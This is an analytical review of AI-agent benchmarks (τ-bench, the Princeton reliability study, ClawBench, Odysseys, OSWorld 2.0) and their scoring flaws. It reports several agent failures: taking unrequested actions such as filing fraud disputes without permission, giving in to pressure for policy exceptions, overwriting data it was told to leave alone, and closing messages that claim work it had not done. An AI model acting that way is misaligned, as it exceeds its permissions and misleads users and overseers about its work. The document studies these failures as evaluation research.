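Sierra has since adopted many of Amazon's corrections and some from Anthropic. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* also lists 24 tasks with known problems, but it cites the Amazon paper, so its count is not independent. A Princeton study of reliability uses the other 26 tasks.

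### Errors at state-changing steps

Cuadron and colleagues also argue that errors at state-changing steps decide whether a task succeeds. For each task, they counted the state-changing and read-only actions in one successful run, then measured how far the counts in every other run differed from these, in either direction. They used logistic regression to estimate how much the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) changed with each difference.

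In the airline tests, each extra or missing state-changing action cut the odds of success by 87% for GPT-5, 91% for Qwen3-Thinking and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4. In the retail tests, the reductions were 65%, 55% and 92%. (The paper's abstract lists the 96% under retail, but its results table lists it under airline.) Each extra or missing read-only action cut the odds by between 1% and 19%. For an agent that would otherwise succeed 80% of the time, the GPT-5 airline estimates imply that one extra or missing state-changing action lowers the chance of success to about 34%, while one extra or missing read-only action lowers it to about 79%.

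This result is less surprising than it looks, because the grader compares databases and only a state-changing action can alter a database. An unneeded cancellation therefore fails the task almost by definition, while an unneeded search cannot fail it on its own.

A count of actions also cannot show where a mistake began. If an agent misreads a reservation and so cancels a flight it should have kept, the regression attributes the failure to the cancellation, though the misreading caused it. If the agent books one flight as expected but picks the wrong date, the counts match and the regression shows no deviation.

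The safeguard is better evidence because it changes what happens at these steps. Before each state-changing call, a second model restates the call in plain language and asks the customer to confirm it. The system also reminds the agent of the relevant rules at that point and cuts the conversation history down to the parts that matter. State-changing calls make up 14–18% of all steps, so the customer confirms about one step in six.

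On the corrected airline tasks, the safeguard raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate by almost 20 points. GPT-5 gained only 3, which on 50 tasks is one or two more successes per run. Scores fell slightly in two cases, by 1.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4 on the corrected retail tasks and by 0.6 for GPT-5 on the original retail tasks. When Cuadron and colleagues tested the safeguard's parts separately on Qwen3-Thinking, reminders and confirmation each added about 10 points on the airline tasks. On the retail tasks, either one alone worked better than both together.

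The results support checking before an agent takes a state-changing step, at least for weaker models. They do not show that this is the only good place to check, because the experiment did not include the same reminders and questions before lookups. The simulated customer also has an exact goal and reads each confirmation request, which a person in a hurry may not do.

Some violations also can't be detected from the call alone. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a separate checker that reads the conversation before each state-changing call. Most of the requirements its software generated for the airline concern what people said, such as whether the customer agreed after seeing a full summary. A checker that looked only at the flight number and payment method would miss violations of these requirements.

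Stronger models still make unnecessary changes. In the banking test, Sierra found that many models took the right actions and then added others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer needed only a new card.

### What a high score shows

*PolicyGuard* classifies 24 of the 50 airline tasks as ones the agent should refuse (not the same 24 that Amazon corrected). An agent that refused every request would leave the database in the correct state in up to 48% of tasks. That is more than GPT-4o's 35% in 2024, although the two figures may be based on different versions of the answer key. An airline score is therefore much more informative when it separates refusals from completed changes, as *PolicyGuard* does.

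Mistakes by the simulated customer can also make an agent look worse than it is. Barres and colleagues had people read 100 airline conversations and found customer errors in 47. In 13 of those, the errors made the task impossible. The rates were 40% and 12% in retail, and 16% and 6% in telecom, where the phone's functions limit what the customer can do. With that simulator, a perfect agent would have scored about 87% on the airline tasks. Scores above 80% may therefore be closer to the highest achievable score than they appear, unless newer simulators make fewer such errors.

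In other ways, the simulated customer is too easy to serve, because it follows instructions and answers in clean text. In telecom tasks, agents did better with a customer described as patient and fairly comfortable with phones than with one described as overwhelmed by technology, and Barres and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not properly model the gap between an expert and a novice. The records also don't change while the agent is thinking.

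Developers may also train models on this kind of task. *MUA-RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, to train agents that deal with users through tools, and tests them on τ-bench and τ²-bench. Barres and colleagues mention another project that generated simulated conversations to fine-tune agents for τ-bench. Such training is legitimate, since a company might well want a model that has practised customer service. Leaked test material is a more serious problem. In December 2025, Princeton removed one agent's results from *TAU-bench Airline* because the agent's instructions contained examples from the test.

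The banking results suggest that skill at the older tasks carries over only partly. Leading models pass more than 80% of tasks when the policy is short and the functions are listed, but in May 2026 the best model passed 37% of the banking tasks. The banking tasks differ from the older ones in several ways, so the gap does not show how much of the older scores came from practice and how much from easier conditions.

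Despite these faults, these tests give the clearest evidence available on whether agents can carry out transactions. An agent fails if the reservation is missing, however persuasive its closing message, and every model is tested with the same records and rules. The tasks are also public, so Amazon's reviewers could find the wrong answers and Sierra could correct them. On its leaderboard, Sierra marks a result as verified only if the submission includes the full conversations, which let outsiders check whether a failure came from the agent, the simulated customer or the answer key.

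## What happens when a task is run again or slightly changed

A company that uses an agent on its service desk will receive the same request many times. Customers will word it differently, the database will sometimes be slow, and a software update may change how dates appear. A score from one run through a fixed set of tasks does not show how well the agent handles repeated requests or these changes.

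*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how reliable agents are. The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. One was the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with no known errors. The other was GAIA, whose 165 questions require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Only the airline tasks involve transactions.

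### Four dimensions of reliability

Aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries have long treated reliability as more than an average success rate. Rabanser and colleagues took four dimensions from their standards:

- Consistency is how far repeated runs of a task give the same result, through similar steps and at similar cost.
- Robustness is how well an agent's accuracy holds up when the request is reworded, a tool fails or the data arrive in another format.
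- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how rarely the agent breaks rules, and how little harm it does when it breaks one.

Overall reliability is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. The team reports safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have a high average.

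The researchers ran each task five times without changes. They also ran the tasks with reworded requests, tool faults and altered data formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words, to zero. Some variation remains even then, for example from rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

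### Scoring consistency

For each task, let p be the share of runs that succeed. The task's outcome consistency is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

and an agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. It scores 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

The preprint used a different formula, which gave zero to every task with mixed results, so a task that failed once in five runs scored the same as one that failed twice. The final paper uses the corrected formula. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's results, credits four readers with spotting the mistake.

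Even the corrected score makes unstable agents look slightly better than they are. Milletarì and Kundu model repeated runs as draws with a fixed chance of success. Under that model, a task with a true 50% chance would score 0.2 on average over five runs instead of 0, because five runs can agree by luck and can never split exactly in half.

The team also closed three leaks in GAIA that had let agents open a folder containing the answers, see the benchmark's name in file paths, and find copies of the answers online. An agent that looks up the answers will seem both accurate and consistent, so these leaks could have distorted both measures.

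### Whether an agent knows it has failed

A company could tolerate some failures if the agent flagged them. Calibration measures whether the agent's stated confidence is right on average. The researchers sort the tasks into groups by stated confidence and compute

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |y_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in group b, N is the total number of tasks, y_b is the share of the group's tasks that the agent completed, and c_b is its average confidence on them. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on 60 tasks and completes 75% of them, and reports 50% confidence on 40 others and completes 45%. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, which average 11 points when weighted by group size, so the agent's calibration is 0.89.

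An agent that completes 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help identify which tasks failed. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a successful task received a higher confidence rating than a failed one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Their overall predictability score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

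The most accurate agent on the tracker completes 80.0% of tasks but scores only 0.54 on discrimination. It scores 0.80 on calibration and 0.81 on predictability. An equally accurate agent that always claimed complete certainty would score 0.80 on both calibration and predictability, so this agent's confidence ratings were almost useless. Another agent, with 74.6% accuracy, scored much higher on calibration (0.93) and discrimination (0.75).

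Confidence ratings were especially weak on the airline tasks, where all the agents were badly overconfident, although newer Claude models did somewhat better. For most models, setting aside the tasks an agent was least sure about improved accuracy no more than setting tasks aside at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit. An airline that checked only the bookings its agent had doubts about would miss many of the wrong ones.

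### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

The study's main conclusion is that accuracy improved greatly over two years, but reliability improved only slightly. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The table shows five of the 15 agents.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
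| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 49.9% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

These two ranges are not directly comparable. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 on outcome consistency, higher than ten more accurate agents, because an agent that fails a task every time counts as consistent. As such an agent improves, it starts to pass some tasks some of the time, so its consistency falls before it rises. However, the four most accurate agents also have the four highest outcome consistency scores.

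Robustness measures the share of its own accuracy that an agent keeps, so a weak agent can score as well as a strong one. Even the lowest score is 0.84, which leaves little room to improve. Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the difference in overall reliability between the highest- and lowest-scoring agents.

Predictability, one of the reliability measures used by Rabanser and colleagues, depends on accuracy, although they describe their measures as independent of raw accuracy. An agent that is always certain has a predictability score equal to its accuracy. Part of the measured rise in reliability therefore reflects higher accuracy, and the six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable.

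The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that agents with almost the same accuracy can differ a good deal in consistency. The two agents with accuracy near 50% had consistency scores of 0.55 and 0.67. A score of 0.55 means that between 47% and 70% of tasks had mixed results over five runs, depending on how the runs split. For a score of 0.67, the range is 34% to 52%.

Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks but barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The lag is therefore clearer on open-ended research questions than on transactions. But the airline result comes from only 26 tasks. Even if an agent always passed 80% of them and always failed the rest, its score would have a standard error of about 8 points as an estimate of its performance on similar tasks. Running the same tasks more times would not reduce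 that error.

### Wrong charges and refunds

GPT-4o scored safety by checking the record of each run for broken rules. On the airline tasks, violations included making changes the customer had not asked for, skipping identity checks, charging or refunding the wrong amount, and giving in to a customer who pushed for an exception.

The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Severe violations were rare, and the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Across both benchmarks, the least accurate agent broke no rules in 67% of tasks. The most accurate agent broke none in 99%, but at that rate it would still break a rule in about ten of every thousand requests.

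These counts depend on GPT-4o's judgement, and the team lists safety measures validated by people as future work. It is easier to check whether the customer paid the right amount than whether the agent gave in to pressure, because the records show the payment.

### Reworded requests and new formats

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each request five times the way people really type, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. On the airline tasks, they also told the simulated customer to keep writing in the new style. Each robustness score is the agent's accuracy under the changed conditions divided by its original accuracy, capped at 1.

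Rewording requests reduced accuracy more than the other changes did. Agents scored between 0.76 and 0.96 on reworded requests, so the most sensitive one lost about a quarter of its accuracy. Most leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, while several dropped sharply on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline's small set of functions limits the errors a misreading can cause. On GAIA, a slightly different reading can lead an agent to run the wrong web search, and every later step then builds on the results.

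The rewritten requests may differ in difficulty. In the paper's example, the original request is for the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower. One rewritten version names Paris, so the agent doesn't have to work out which city is meant. If other rewordings gave similar help, the test would understate how sensitive agents are to wording.

Format changes caused less trouble, with scores from 0.82 to 1.00. In the airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues changed times such as 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM, renamed fields, and placed each reply inside an extra layer of data. Software translated the agent's renamed fields back before they reached the database. A real update can change more than labels, and the researchers say their test covers only some of the changes an agent would meet in use.

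### Announced and silent faults

Results with broken tools differ widely between benchmarks. Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when the researchers injected faults, and the lowest score was 0.81. But on PlanBench-XL, another benchmark for tool-using agents, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 51.9% to 11.4% when tools failed silently.

The kinds of fault explain at least part of the difference. A silent fault gives the agent no error message, so it may treat a missing or wrong result as a real one. Most of the Princeton faults announced themselves:

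| Fault | Share of injected faults |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 30% |
| Server error | 25% |
| Too many requests | 20% |
| Network failure | 15% |
| Incomplete data | 5% |
| Malformed response | 3% |
| Empty response | 2% |

The four most common types, which make up 90% of the total, produce an explicit error. A timeout error, for example, indicates that the agent has no answer yet, so it can try again. If a failed flight search returns an empty list instead of an error, the agent may tell the customer that the airline has no flights that day.

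Most of the Princeton faults may never have reached the agents at all. The software injected a fault into 20% of calls, but the paper's pseudocode then retries the call up to three times, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in only 10.5% of cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the experiment ran as the pseudocode shows, about 2% of calls returned a fault to the agent, and only about 0.2% returned one of the three types without an explicit error. In a run of ten calls, an agent would meet some fault about 19% of the time and one of those three types about 2% of the time. (The paper's text describes the agent as the one that retries.)

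The two results are therefore compatible. The Princeton study found that agents cope with occasional, mostly obvious errors, but it had too few silent faults to show whether agents cope with those. The studies also used different tasks, and the Princeton study did not include GPT-5.4, so the type of fault may not explain the whole gap. Silent faults are the greater worry for transactions, because an agent that gets no error when a payment fails may tell the customer that the booking is complete.

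### The same tools with different details

Repeated runs of a task can end the same way but take different routes. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) compared the routes six models took through 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and emailing her about a meeting. Each model ran each task ten times, for 1,140 runs in total. The tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

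Across runs, the agents mostly called the same tools in the same order. The average similarity between two runs' tool sequences was 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The details they entered, such as search terms, dates and message text, matched less well, with an average of 0.69. That average was 0.72 for clear requests and 0.52 for vague ones.

Agents also failed more often when their tool sequences varied more between runs of the same task. When a model's sequences for a task had a similarity of at least 0.90, 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% below that threshold. A difficult or vague task could cause both the variation and the failures, so this does not show that a steadier sequence makes an agent more accurate.

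Yagubyan found no significant link between variation in the details and failure, and called this variation benign. That seems reasonable for two wordings of the same email, but his grading also checked important details, such as a meeting's date and start time, so a run with the wrong date failed. His result therefore suggests that most of the variation was harmless in these tasks, but it doesn't show that a booking agent can safely vary the date or the payment card.

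The Princeton researchers found less stability in the order of actions than Yagubyan did. Their agents used similar types of action from run to run, with scores from 0.77 to 0.90, but put them in different orders, with scores from 0.58 to 0.78. Yagubyan measured order in much the same way, so task length is a likely reason for the difference. Even his hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, which leaves few ways to vary the order. Such short runs also weaken his advice to monitor just the first two calls. When runs differed, the first difference came in those two calls 60% of the time, but two calls are most of a three-call run.

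Yagubyan, working alone, tested six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. He set the temperature to 1.0, a common default, so his agents ran with more randomness than most of Princeton's.

### Repeated runs of longer tasks

Results on office tasks of two or three calls are weak evidence about longer jobs. Khanal and colleagues sorted their 396 tasks by how long a person would need to complete them. Average single-attempt success fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more, though most of the drop came before the half-hour mark.

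A model's rank sometimes changed between short and long tasks. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, 94.9%, but fell to 66.7% on the longest, while MiniMax M2.5 fell only from 93.9% to 82.8%. Khanal and colleagues call the order on the longest tasks a reliability ranking, but it is based on average success, not on whether a model completes the same task every time.

The researchers also compared how much results varied on long and short tasks. For the four strongest models, the variance on tasks of more than half an hour was 2.4 to 2.6 times the variance on shorter tasks. For the weakest model, it was only about a quarter of the variance on shorter tasks. They conclude that a large increase in variance is a sign of capability.

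That pattern follows almost entirely from average success rates. Pass/fail results have a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest when an agent succeeds half the time and shrinks toward zero as it nears always succeeding or always failing. Qwen3 32B succeeded on 72.7% of the shorter tasks and 48.8% of the longer ones. Those two figures alone imply that the variance on longer tasks is 1.26 times the variance on shorter ones, the same ratio Khanal and colleagues report. An agent can therefore look steady on this measure because it nearly always fails, as it can on Princeton's consistency score.

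The researchers also measured how often a run ended before the agent had finished the first subtask. For GLM-4.5 Air, this share rose from 1% of runs on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. For DeepSeek V3, it rose from 2% to 11%. The researchers take this as support for their view that mistakes cluster, but these runs failed before later subtasks could add any errors, so long tasks may be harder from the start.

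### Repeating tasks on a desktop computer

The measure pass^k counts only the tasks that an agent completes on every run. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) used it on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop computer tasks. They ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks but every time on only about 36%, so its results were mixed on about 42%.

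Randomness in the model's choice of words explains only part of the variation between runs of the same task. Researchers removed this randomness from three smaller open models and ran each task three times. The share of tasks that succeeded every time rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. OpenCUA's results still varied between runs, since 25.9% of its single runs succeeded but only 18.0% of tasks succeeded all three times.

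For three stronger models, the researchers changed the screen's appearance, the wording of the instructions, or the help available after a failed attempt. The table gives the share of tasks completed in all three runs. A run with retries counts as a success if any attempt works.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
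| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, with no explanation | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries, with an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Cosmetic changes significantly reduced consistency only for Claude. Clearer instructions helped all three models, and they helped GPT-5 and Claude slightly more than retries without an explanation did. Some apparent unreliability therefore comes from an agent guessing differently each time about what the user wants.

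The size of that improvement depends on how the researchers clarified the instructions. They used the benchmark's grading code to find out what each task required, so the new wording told the agent more about what the grader would check. A real user has no grading code, but she usually knows what she wants, so an agent can ask her which of two credit cards to use instead of guessing.

In the retries that included an explanation, a simulated user who could see the grading results told the agent what it had got wrong. A real shopper may not notice a mistake until the order arrives.

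Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tried giving agents a plan drawn from their earlier runs of the same task. Starting from the clearer instructions, two rounds of this raised the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three runs from 57.6% to 65.1%. Kimi's share rose from 38.2% to 42.4%, but Claude's fell from 67.3% to 66.2%. The researchers suspect that Claude's plans left out important steps because it often solved tasks with code, making changes that their software could not detect in the record of the runs. They also told the system which earlier runs had succeeded, so a company that wanted to reuse plans this way would first have to check the results of those runs itself.

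## Tests on live websites and full computers

Agents that order dinner or apply for jobs usually have to use a website, without the functions they can call in simulated customer service. Researchers can test these agents on copies of websites or on the real ones, and the choice affects what the scores mean.

### Rebuilt and live websites

In WebArena, a benchmark from 2023, agents work on five websites that the researchers run themselves. OSWorld, from 2024, gives agents a virtual computer with ordinary office and media programs. A mistaken order costs nothing in these tests, testers can restore the site or computer to the same state before each run, and a program can check afterwards what changed.

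Identical conditions matter especially for comparison shopping, because a price change between two runs can change the right answer. *WebMall* (2025) therefore confines agents to four simulated shops. According to a follow-up study, *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025), the shops contain 4,421 offers taken from real shops' web pages, and the benchmark has 91 tasks. An agent may have to find the cheapest suitable product across the four shops, put it in the cart and complete the checkout.

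Copies of websites leave out much of what makes real sites difficult, such as bot checks, unexpected layouts and each site's own rules for filling in forms. Live sites include all of this, but they keep changing. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found that 47% of 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection based on real sites, no longer worked or had outdated solutions. Live tests must also keep agents from placing real orders, and most have done so by including only tasks that look up information.

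### Inflated scores and faulty graders

By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, a test on 15 live websites. To check how hard the tasks were, Xue and colleagues wrote a simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there. It solved 51% of 100 sampled tasks.

WebVoyager's automatic grader also inflated the results. The grader is a language model that reads the agent's closing message and screenshots, and the message sometimes described things the agent had not done. Xue and colleagues found that the grader agreed with people only 74% to 79% of the time, depending on the model used.

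Their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They told agents not to use Google, and people judged every run. OpenAI's Operator completed 61% of tasks, and Anthropic's agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 56%. The other four agents, including one from early 2024, each completed about 30%. Two agents had therefore improved substantially on the early 2024 agent, though by much less than the WebVoyager scores suggested.

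The software around a model, called a scaffold, affects cost greatly and accuracy somewhat. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran the same benchmark with 12 language models and two scaffolds, SeeAct and Browser-Use. GPT-5 in SeeAct scored highest, at 42.3%, and cost $171. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% in Browser-Use for $1,577, and 36.7% in SeeAct for $246. GPT-5 is newer than Operator but scored well below Operator's 61%, so comparing scores from different scaffolds and graders is a poor way to measure progress.

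Programs that grade runs on rebuilt sites tend to make the opposite mistake and reject successful ones. In a set of WebArena runs that Xue and colleagues reused, people judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had completed 55.1% of tasks, while WebArena's checks counted 30.8% as complete.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. In 16 of them, the agent had done the task. One WebArena agent, for example, had correctly listed five book recommendations. Correcting wrong rejections at that rate would raise a score of 30% by about 7 points. In seven other runs, the agent had no fair chance. In one OSWorld task, for example, it had to report the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery data. Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures, so they could not estimate how many recorded successes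 were wrong.

OSWorld's original tasks take a person about two minutes each, and they no longer distinguish the best agents from one another. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports that the leading agents scored between 79% and 83% by June 2026.

### Orders and applications on real websites

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that end in a submission, such as an order, a booking or an application. The 153 tasks cover 144 live websites and include ordering a meal on DoorDash and applying to rent an apartment on Zillow.

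To prevent real orders, the researchers first have a person complete each task, then identify the browser's request to the website's server that would make it final. When an agent triggers a matching request, the software records its contents and blocks it. Everything before that point happens on the real site. The software blocked the correct request in all 153 human runs without stopping any ordinary page traffic. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks with payments or identity checks that they could not handle safely this way.

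A language model then compares the agent's run with the human one and grades the agent's run as a pass or a fail. The agent can pass by a different route if it reaches an equivalent result.

| Model | Success rate | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | $7.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | $1.02 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | $0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | $1.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | $1.68 |
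| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | $3.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | $0.11 |

All eight models failed on 68 of the tasks. Sonnet 4.6 completed about 62% of the shopping tasks but none of the eight job-search tasks. These models all date from April 2026 or earlier, so the table does not cover the strongest agents of late 2026.

The best score is far below the 79% to 83% that leading agents reach on OSWorld, partly because of bot checks, which OSWorld's tasks rarely involve. Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failures and found that bot checks had caused eight of them. If that sample is typical, completing every task that a bot check stopped would have raised Sonnet 4.6's score to only about 54%.

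GPT-5.4's score reflects how often it quit early more than its skill with websites. It ended 85 of its 153 runs itself, and half of its runs had four tool calls or fewer.

The automatic judge is also less reliable for GPT-5.4 than its overall agreement rate suggests. Zhang and colleagues report that its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 85% of GPT-5.4's 153 runs, which leaves 23 disagreements. The judge passed 10 runs and the reviewers passed 13, which add up to 23, so they did not agree on any successes. The judge did much better for Sonnet 4.6, where it passed 51 runs, the reviewers passed 53, and both passed 47 of the same runs.

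The grading rules sometimes allow an agent to pass without submitting anything, such as when a website requires phone verification that the agent cannot complete. Across all eight models, the judge passed 215 runs, but the software intercepted a final request in only 111, so at least 104 of the passing runs had no intercepted request.

The interception may also have ended some runs too early. On the cosmetics site Soko Glam, Sonnet 4.6 put the right products in the cart and went to the checkout, but the run stopped while it was typing the street address. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a failure to commit to the final step. However, the checkout page had already sent a draft order with an empty address, which triggered the check for the final request. Since an intercepted request ends a run, the test itself may have stopped the agent.

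### Long errands across several websites

*ClawBench* tasks usually involve one website. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 longer tasks that involve several. One asks the agent to find a recipe, check whether a certain size of Dutch oven comes in light green, and find a video about installing a dishwasher part. Another asks it to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, including games, travel and lodging.

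The researchers collected labelled browsing histories from 248 people and used GPT-5.4 to combine related pieces into 90 tasks. They wrote 30 more, and GPT-5.4 generated another 80 from examples, so fewer than half of the 200 tasks come directly from recorded browsing. The agents search, compare and sometimes fill a cart on live sites, but they do not complete purchases, so the results cover only the steps before a transaction.

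Each task has about six requirements, and a language model checks them one at a time. On 120 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, this method's verdict on whether the agent had completed the whole task matched human judgment 93% of the time. The method Xue and colleagues had used, a single verdict on the whole run, matched it 75% of the time.

Opus 4.6 had the best result, meeting every requirement in 44.5% of tasks. It succeeded on 97.8% of easy tasks, 71.7% of medium ones and 11.0% of hard ones. The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of difficulty levels, because 109 of the 200 tasks are hard. It also depends on the 100-step limit, which Opus 4.6 reached on 39% of tasks. With a 200-step limit, the model completed many more tasks.

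A run of 100 steps took Opus 4.6 about half an hour and cost about $2.50. To compare agents on speed as well as success, Jang and colleagues compute

efficiency = (1/N) × Σ (s_i / n_i)

Here N is the number of tasks, s_i is the share of requirements the agent met on task i, and n_i is the number of steps it took. GPT-5.4 had the highest efficiency at 1.15%, followed by GPT-5.4 mini at 1.12% and Opus 4.6 at 1.06%.

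Jang and colleagues take these figures as evidence that agents waste many steps, but an agent could score 100% only by finishing every task in one step. One that met every requirement in 20 steps would score 5%. The measure can also favour agents that stop early. GPT-5.4 mini fully completed only 10.5% of tasks but came close to first place because it averaged about 42 steps, compared with 81 for Opus 4.6. Each step is one call to the model, and GPT-5.4 took about two actions per call, while Opus 4.6 always took one.

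### Strict and partial scores on the same work

*OSWorld 2.0* has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The researchers built 31 websites for these tasks, including email, banking and team chat sites, so that they could control what each site contained.

In one task, an agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's rules, matches receipts in an inbox with charges on a bank account, and finds the employee's details in an old report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should contain. The agent also has to notice an inconsistency in the documents and ask the user about it before submitting the form.

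The grader checks an average of 27 points per task. If these count equally, an agent that gets 26 of 27 right has a partial score of 96% and a strict score of zero. The table compares strict and partial scores on two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model | Strict score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Odysseys* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 68.9% |
| *Odysseys* | GPT-5.4 | 33.5% | 55.4% |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
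| *OSWorld 2.0* | Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

A partial score can't be converted into a strict one. GPT-5.5 met slightly more of the requirements in *OSWorld 2.0* than Opus 4.7 did but finished fewer tasks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page describes the model as state of the art in computer use. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on *OSWorld 2.0*, at about 40 minutes per task, and that its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%. Astra's score is not directly comparable with Opus 4.8's 20.6%, because Astra's is a partial score on the benchmark's offline tasks and Opus 4.8's is a strict score on the full set. Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% is a closer comparison, though the tasks and test conditions still differ.

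Which score is more useful depends on whether a person checks and finishes the agent's work. A half-completed expense claim may save that person time even if several fields are wrong. If the agent submits the claim unchecked, one wrong amount can lead to a rejected claim or an incorrect payment.

Strict success rates also fall sharply as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models compared by task length finished any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

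### Why agents fail

These failures have six broad kinds of cause: perception, operating the page, planning, forgotten constraints, premature claims of completion, and blocked access. *OSWorld 2.0* provides the most detailed evidence on recent models, based on a close study of runs by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI's result for Astra is a single score, so readers cannot tell from it which of these problems remain in that model.

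An agent that works from screenshots sees the page only at intervals. In one *OSWorld 2.0* booking task, a pop-up keeps moving, so its close button is somewhere else by the time the agent clicks. Agents also misjudge shapes and measurements. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each built a model of a bracket from an engineering drawing, and both models looked plausible but had the wrong geometry.

Agents now have less trouble with ordinary buttons and menus. In 2025, wrong or missing filters and sorting options accounted for 58% of Operator's errors, but in *OSWorld 2.0*, leading agents' failures rarely came from an inability to click or write code. Dong and colleagues found that wrong clicks, invalid commands and similar errors caused only 14% of the genuine failures in their sample, while 30% came from agents repeating an action without noticing that it had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27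 times while the page continued to show "No Results".

Models plan poorly in different ways. On *Odysseys*, Opus 4.6 scored zero on 12 tasks, and in half of those it kept gathering information until it ran out of steps without producing the document the user wanted. GPT-5.4 scored zero on seven, and in four of those it wrote a detailed plan and then stopped after a few steps or none. Both models scored zero on every task that involved visiting 10 to 30 venues, because they got stuck in the first stage.

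Forgetting constraints or following outdated ones remains a serious problem for newer models. In an *OSWorld 2.0* purchasing task, one chat message changes a rule while the agent is working, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Opus 4.7 missed one of the approvals. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a row it was supposed to leave alone. In tasks that would take a person hours, agents also lost details they had read correctly much earlier, such as the daily allowances in the expense claim.

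Agents often treat a submitted form as a finished task. In the expense task, an agent read the rules, compared the bank charges and submitted the claim, but the claim could still have wrong fields or missing documents. The models in *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from and repairing mistakes. This share may be low partly because they detected few mistakes, but the low strict scores show that many errors remained.

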